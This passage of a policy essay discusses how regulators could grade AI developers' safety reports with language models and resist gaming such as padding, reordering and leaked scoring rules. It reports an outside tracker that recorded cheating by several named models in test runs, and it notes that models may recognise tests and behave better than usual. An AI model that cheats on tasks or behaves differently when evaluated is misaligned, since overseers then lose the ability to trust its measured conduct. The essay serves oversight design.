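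The method would be harder to use on AI developers than on phone users. There are too few developers to estimate the weights precisely, and there is no agreed measure of the true quality of their safety work. A regulator could at least measure what it costs to game a score by paying skilled writers to raise a draft's score without adding facts. It would have to repeat the test as language models improved, because a change that takes a writer a day now might soon take a model seconds.

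### Secret and changing rules

A developer will find it harder to tailor its report to a secret rule, but rules leak, as Hardt and colleagues warned, and a regulator's staff may later work for the companies they supervised. Punishing a company under a rule it couldn't have known is also unfair, and a court might overturn the penalty.

A regulator can reduce this problem by using a secret score only to decide which reports to examine closely. Similarly, the US Internal Revenue Service keeps secret a formula that helps it select tax returns for audit, but the tax a person owes depends on published law. A developer could still complain that the regulator's score singled it out unfairly, so someone independent should be able to inspect the formula behind the score.

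Another option is to publish all the possible questions without saying which ones will count. Suppose a regulator publishes 60 questions and draws 15 at random to score each report. A developer that left out the answer to one awkward question would have a 25% chance of losing marks each time, and a 68% chance of losing them at least once over four reports. Its safest choice would be to answer all 60, and no developer could complain that a question was a surprise. Scores based on different questions are hard to compare, though, as the changing editions of the Foundation Model Transparency Index showed. Scoring a few of the same questions every time would help.

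### Several models, several orders and some people

A developer can tune a draft to one grading model more easily than to several. If padding fools each of three models 20% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, it will fool a majority about 10% of the time. But models often share weaknesses, and a majority vote doesn't help when the same padding fools all three.

A regulator should also avoid grading a developer's report with the developer's own model, since models tend to favour text they wrote. The obvious alternatives are models from the developer's competitors. The regulator could avoid sending confidential reports to a rival by running openly available models itself, but a competitor's model might still be biased.

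Shuffling addresses a different weakness, which Levy's students exploit by rearranging a company's disclosure. A regulator could have each model grade a report with its sections in five different orders, and send the report to a person if the grades differed. With three models, the fifteen readings would still cost much less than an expert's time. The sections should stay whole because an argument may not make sense with its paragraphs out of order.

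Shuffling doesn't solve the problem of length, because the bad news is still one paragraph among hundreds. To address length, the regulator can ask about each risk separately and put the answers next to the final question, as Liu and Liu did with loan terms and lawsuits.

Human reviewers should read some high-scoring reports as well as the doubtful ones, because if they read only low-scoring reports they will miss padding that raised a grade. The random sample needs to be fairly large. If padding earned the grade in 5% of high-scoring sections, a reviewer who read ten high-scoring sections at random would have a 40% chance of finding a case. A 90% chance would require reading about 45.

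This work needs expert staff. In their statement, the drafters of the European Commission's safety chapter called for 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit and 200 to implement the AI Act as a whole. The AI Office can also draw on a panel of 60 independent experts, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

### Comparison with outside tests

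A developer can't improve an outsider's results by rewriting its own report. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own tests, which cover 25 scenarios. The tracker recorded cheating in 0.8% of runs by OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 62.8% by Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. If a system card described cheating as very rare and the tracker found it in half of the model's runs, a regulator would have good reason to ask for an explanation.

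A developer's results may differ from the tracker's for an innocent reason, because two tests of "cheating" can use different tasks, tools and definitions. A developer could also game the comparison by training its model on the tracker's scenarios, or the model might recognise the test and behave better than usual. Testers can keep some scenarios private and replace them regularly, though this is expensive.

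For internal models, outside reviews such as METR's can reveal what a public report leaves out, but the reviewers depend on the developer for access and often for permission to publish. The Code partly corrects this. Developers must give the AI Office any available reports from the outside evaluators they used, subject to confidentiality, and the evaluators are to keep control over whether to publish their findings. New York and California rely more on the developer's own summaries, requiring large developers to regularly send officials a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.

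### How long a report should be

In 2026, the SEC has pushed for shorter company filings, partly so that investors don't have to search through unimportant details for what matters. Levy objects that language models make length matter less. This is more true for finding a fact than for judging how important it is.

The same debate applies to safety reports. At 300 words a page, Anthropic's 319-page card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 would be about as long as the longest document Liu and Liu tested. A strict page limit would make such a card easier to read as a whole, but it would also give developers an excuse to withhold awkward results and the settings outsiders need to repeat a test.

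A regulator could instead limit the length of the summary but not the evidence. The summary would give the worst result in each area of risk, how it compares with the previous model's, and where to find the details. This would address the complaint that reassuring headlines hide declines in safety. Developers would polish the summary more than any other part, so a regulator should start by checking it against the rest of the report.

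### The cost of being open

Closer scrutiny can hurt the developer that discloses the most. Suppose one developer has ten safety problems and reports nine, while another has four and reports one. A program that counts reported problems would rate the first as nine times worse, even though it left out only 10% of its problems, compared with 75% for the second. A regulator could reward openness by reserving its harshest penalties for problems that a developer knew about but didn't report, and that outsiders later found. This works only if outsiders have a reasonable chance of finding unreported problems.

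Under the Code, reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. This gives companies some reassurance, but it doesn't protect them from critical headlines or a letter from Congress. If all developers had to report the same facts, an honest answer would stand out less. Companies also couldn't refuse to take part, as they can with the transparency index.

Staff can report problems that a program could not find in the published text. California's law forbids developers from retaliating against employees responsible for managing critical safety risks who report serious dangers or violations to the authorities. The European Commission says the AI Office has opened a confidential channel for people who work with AI providers. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), New York's final law omits the whistleblower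 protections and the requirement for outside audits that were in earlier drafts.
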